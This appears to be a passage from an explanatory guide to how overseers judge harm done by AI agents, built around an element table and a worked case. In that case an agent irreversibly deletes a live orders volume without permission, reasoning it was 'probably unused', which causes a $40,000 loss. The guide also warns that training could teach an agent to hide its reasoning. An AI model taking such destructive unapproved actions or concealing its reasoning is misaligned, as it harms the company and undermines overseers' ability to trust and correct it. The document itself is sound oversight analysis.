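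Consent is the most common defence for an agent, but an overseer must not count it twice. The deletion table already requires that the agent had no permission, so valid consent means that element is not met and no separate defence is needed. If the table covered only the deletion and the loss, the overseer would need a separate step to check whether the person who consented had authority over the data and understood what would happen to it.

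A user's instruction is a weaker defense than the consent of the person harmed. If a user tells an agent to delete a colleague's files, that doesn't mean the colleague has consented. People who commit crimes usually can't excuse themselves by saying their boss told them to. But the overseer should still record the instruction, because the user may deserve more of the blame than the agent's developer. If the agent reasonably believed the files belonged to the user, the overseer should record that mistake in the mental-state row.

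Necessity covers harm done to prevent something worse. Suppose malicious software is spreading from a volume of live orders, and an agent deletes the volume to save ten others. It knows the orders will be lost, so the harm finding may be complete. The overseer would then check whether the agent prevented a greater harm, whether it could have disconnected the volume instead, and whether its own carelessness had caused the emergency. If recklessness is the required mental state, the overseer will already have considered much of this in the harm finding, because a justified risk isn't reckless.

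A successful defence should produce the finding "caused property loss, justified", not "no harm", because the company may still have data to recover.

### Which rows each use needs

An overseer rarely needs to establish every element. Requiring more elements lowers the chance of catching a real harm, and some elements are irrelevant to the decision.

| Use | Rows to check | How to treat "undetermined" |
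|---|---|---|
| Triage of damage | The act and the result | As possible damage, until someone has looked |
| Training signal | The act and the circumstances the agent could have discovered | Leave the run out |
| Incident report | Every row, followed by defences | Report it, with the missing evidence |
| Decision to release a model | The act, permission and mental states over many runs, including failed attempts | Report how many runs it affects, and investigate the serious ones |

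For triage, speed matters and a missed loss is expensive. If each check catches 95% of true cases, a company that requires two checks would find about 90% of real losses, compared with 77% if it required all five. It can assess the agent's mental state after restoring the data.

A training signal should depend as little as possible on luck. If an agent deletes two volumes without looking and only one holds live data, rewarding it for deleting the empty one would reinforce skipping the check. Training on the mental-state findings is also risky. An agent that loses reward for writing "probably unused" might learn to stop writing it while deleting just as many volumes. It is safer to penalise the missing check and keep the agent's written reasoning as evidence for overseers.

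An incident report should include the whole table because its readers have different decisions to make. An insurer may want to know the loss and its cause, while the developer wants to know what the agent noticed.

One run is seldom enough to decide whether to release a model. A developer needs to know how often the model disregards risks it has noticed and how often it knowingly or purposely does harm, counting failed attempts. Since people often confuse knowledge with recklessness, the developer should also look at the probabilities of harm that the model gave.

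### The verdict in the deletion case

The table below is the verdict for an incident report. It assumes that before the overseers read the run, they had adopted the rule about confirming irreversible actions, and that a log shows that the order system wrote to the volume that morning. The percentages are invented. In practice, each could be the share of similar "yes" answers that people confirmed in the labelled sample.

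| Element | Finding | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sent the delete command | Yes | 99% | The trajectory and the server's log match |
| The volume held data still in use | Yes | 98% | The log from that morning |
| The agent was reckless about that | Yes | 90% | "Probably unused"; restored copies put the chance of live data at about 15%; a check would have taken ten seconds |
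| The agent had no permission | Yes | 90% | The task did not clearly imply deleting this volume, and nobody confirmed it |
| The agent was reckless about that | Undetermined | None given | Its reasoning doesn't mention permission, and nobody has questioned the restored copies about it |
| The company lost the orders and paid to rebuild them | Yes | 97% | A failed recovery, a search for other copies, invoices and time sheets |
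| The agent was reckless about that | Yes | 75% | It was aware that the data might be live, but may have assumed that a backup existed |
| The deletion caused the loss | Yes | 98% | The orders would have survived without it, and the loss was not a remote effect |

The harm finding is therefore undetermined. The agent deleted live orders without permission and caused a $40,000 loss. It was reckless about whether the data was in use, but the evidence doesn't yet show whether it was reckless about its lack of permission. It did not aim to cause the loss or know that the volume was live. No defence applies, because there was no emergency and the instruction to clear "old files" has already been counted as evidence about permission.

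Seven of the eight rows are "yes", and the eighth is unsettled. Multiplying the seven confidences gives only a 56% chance that all seven answers are correct. The doubts probably overlap, so the true chance could be higher. Without any assumption about how the doubts are related, the chance lies between 47% and 75%. The weakest row is recklessness about the loss, and the overseer could strengthen it by asking restored copies whether they expected a backup.

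"Violated laws" needs a separate verdict. A human contractor who did the same thing would not have violated paragraphs (B) or (C) of the federal computer-damage statute. Whether the contractor would have violated paragraph (A) is undetermined, because it depends on the meaning of "intentionally", a legal question that more evidence about the agent would not settle.

To settle whether the agent was reckless about permission, the overseer should ask the restored copies whether the company would want to approve the deletion. If most copies see a substantial chance that they lack permission, and reruns with a plain hint about that risk don't stop them, the row becomes a fairly confident "yes". If the copies never considered permission until someone asked, the agent was at most negligent about it and the harm finding fails. The company could still decide about customer refunds today, because that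 decision depends only on the five outward rows. All five are "yes", with a combined confidence of about 83% if they are independent.
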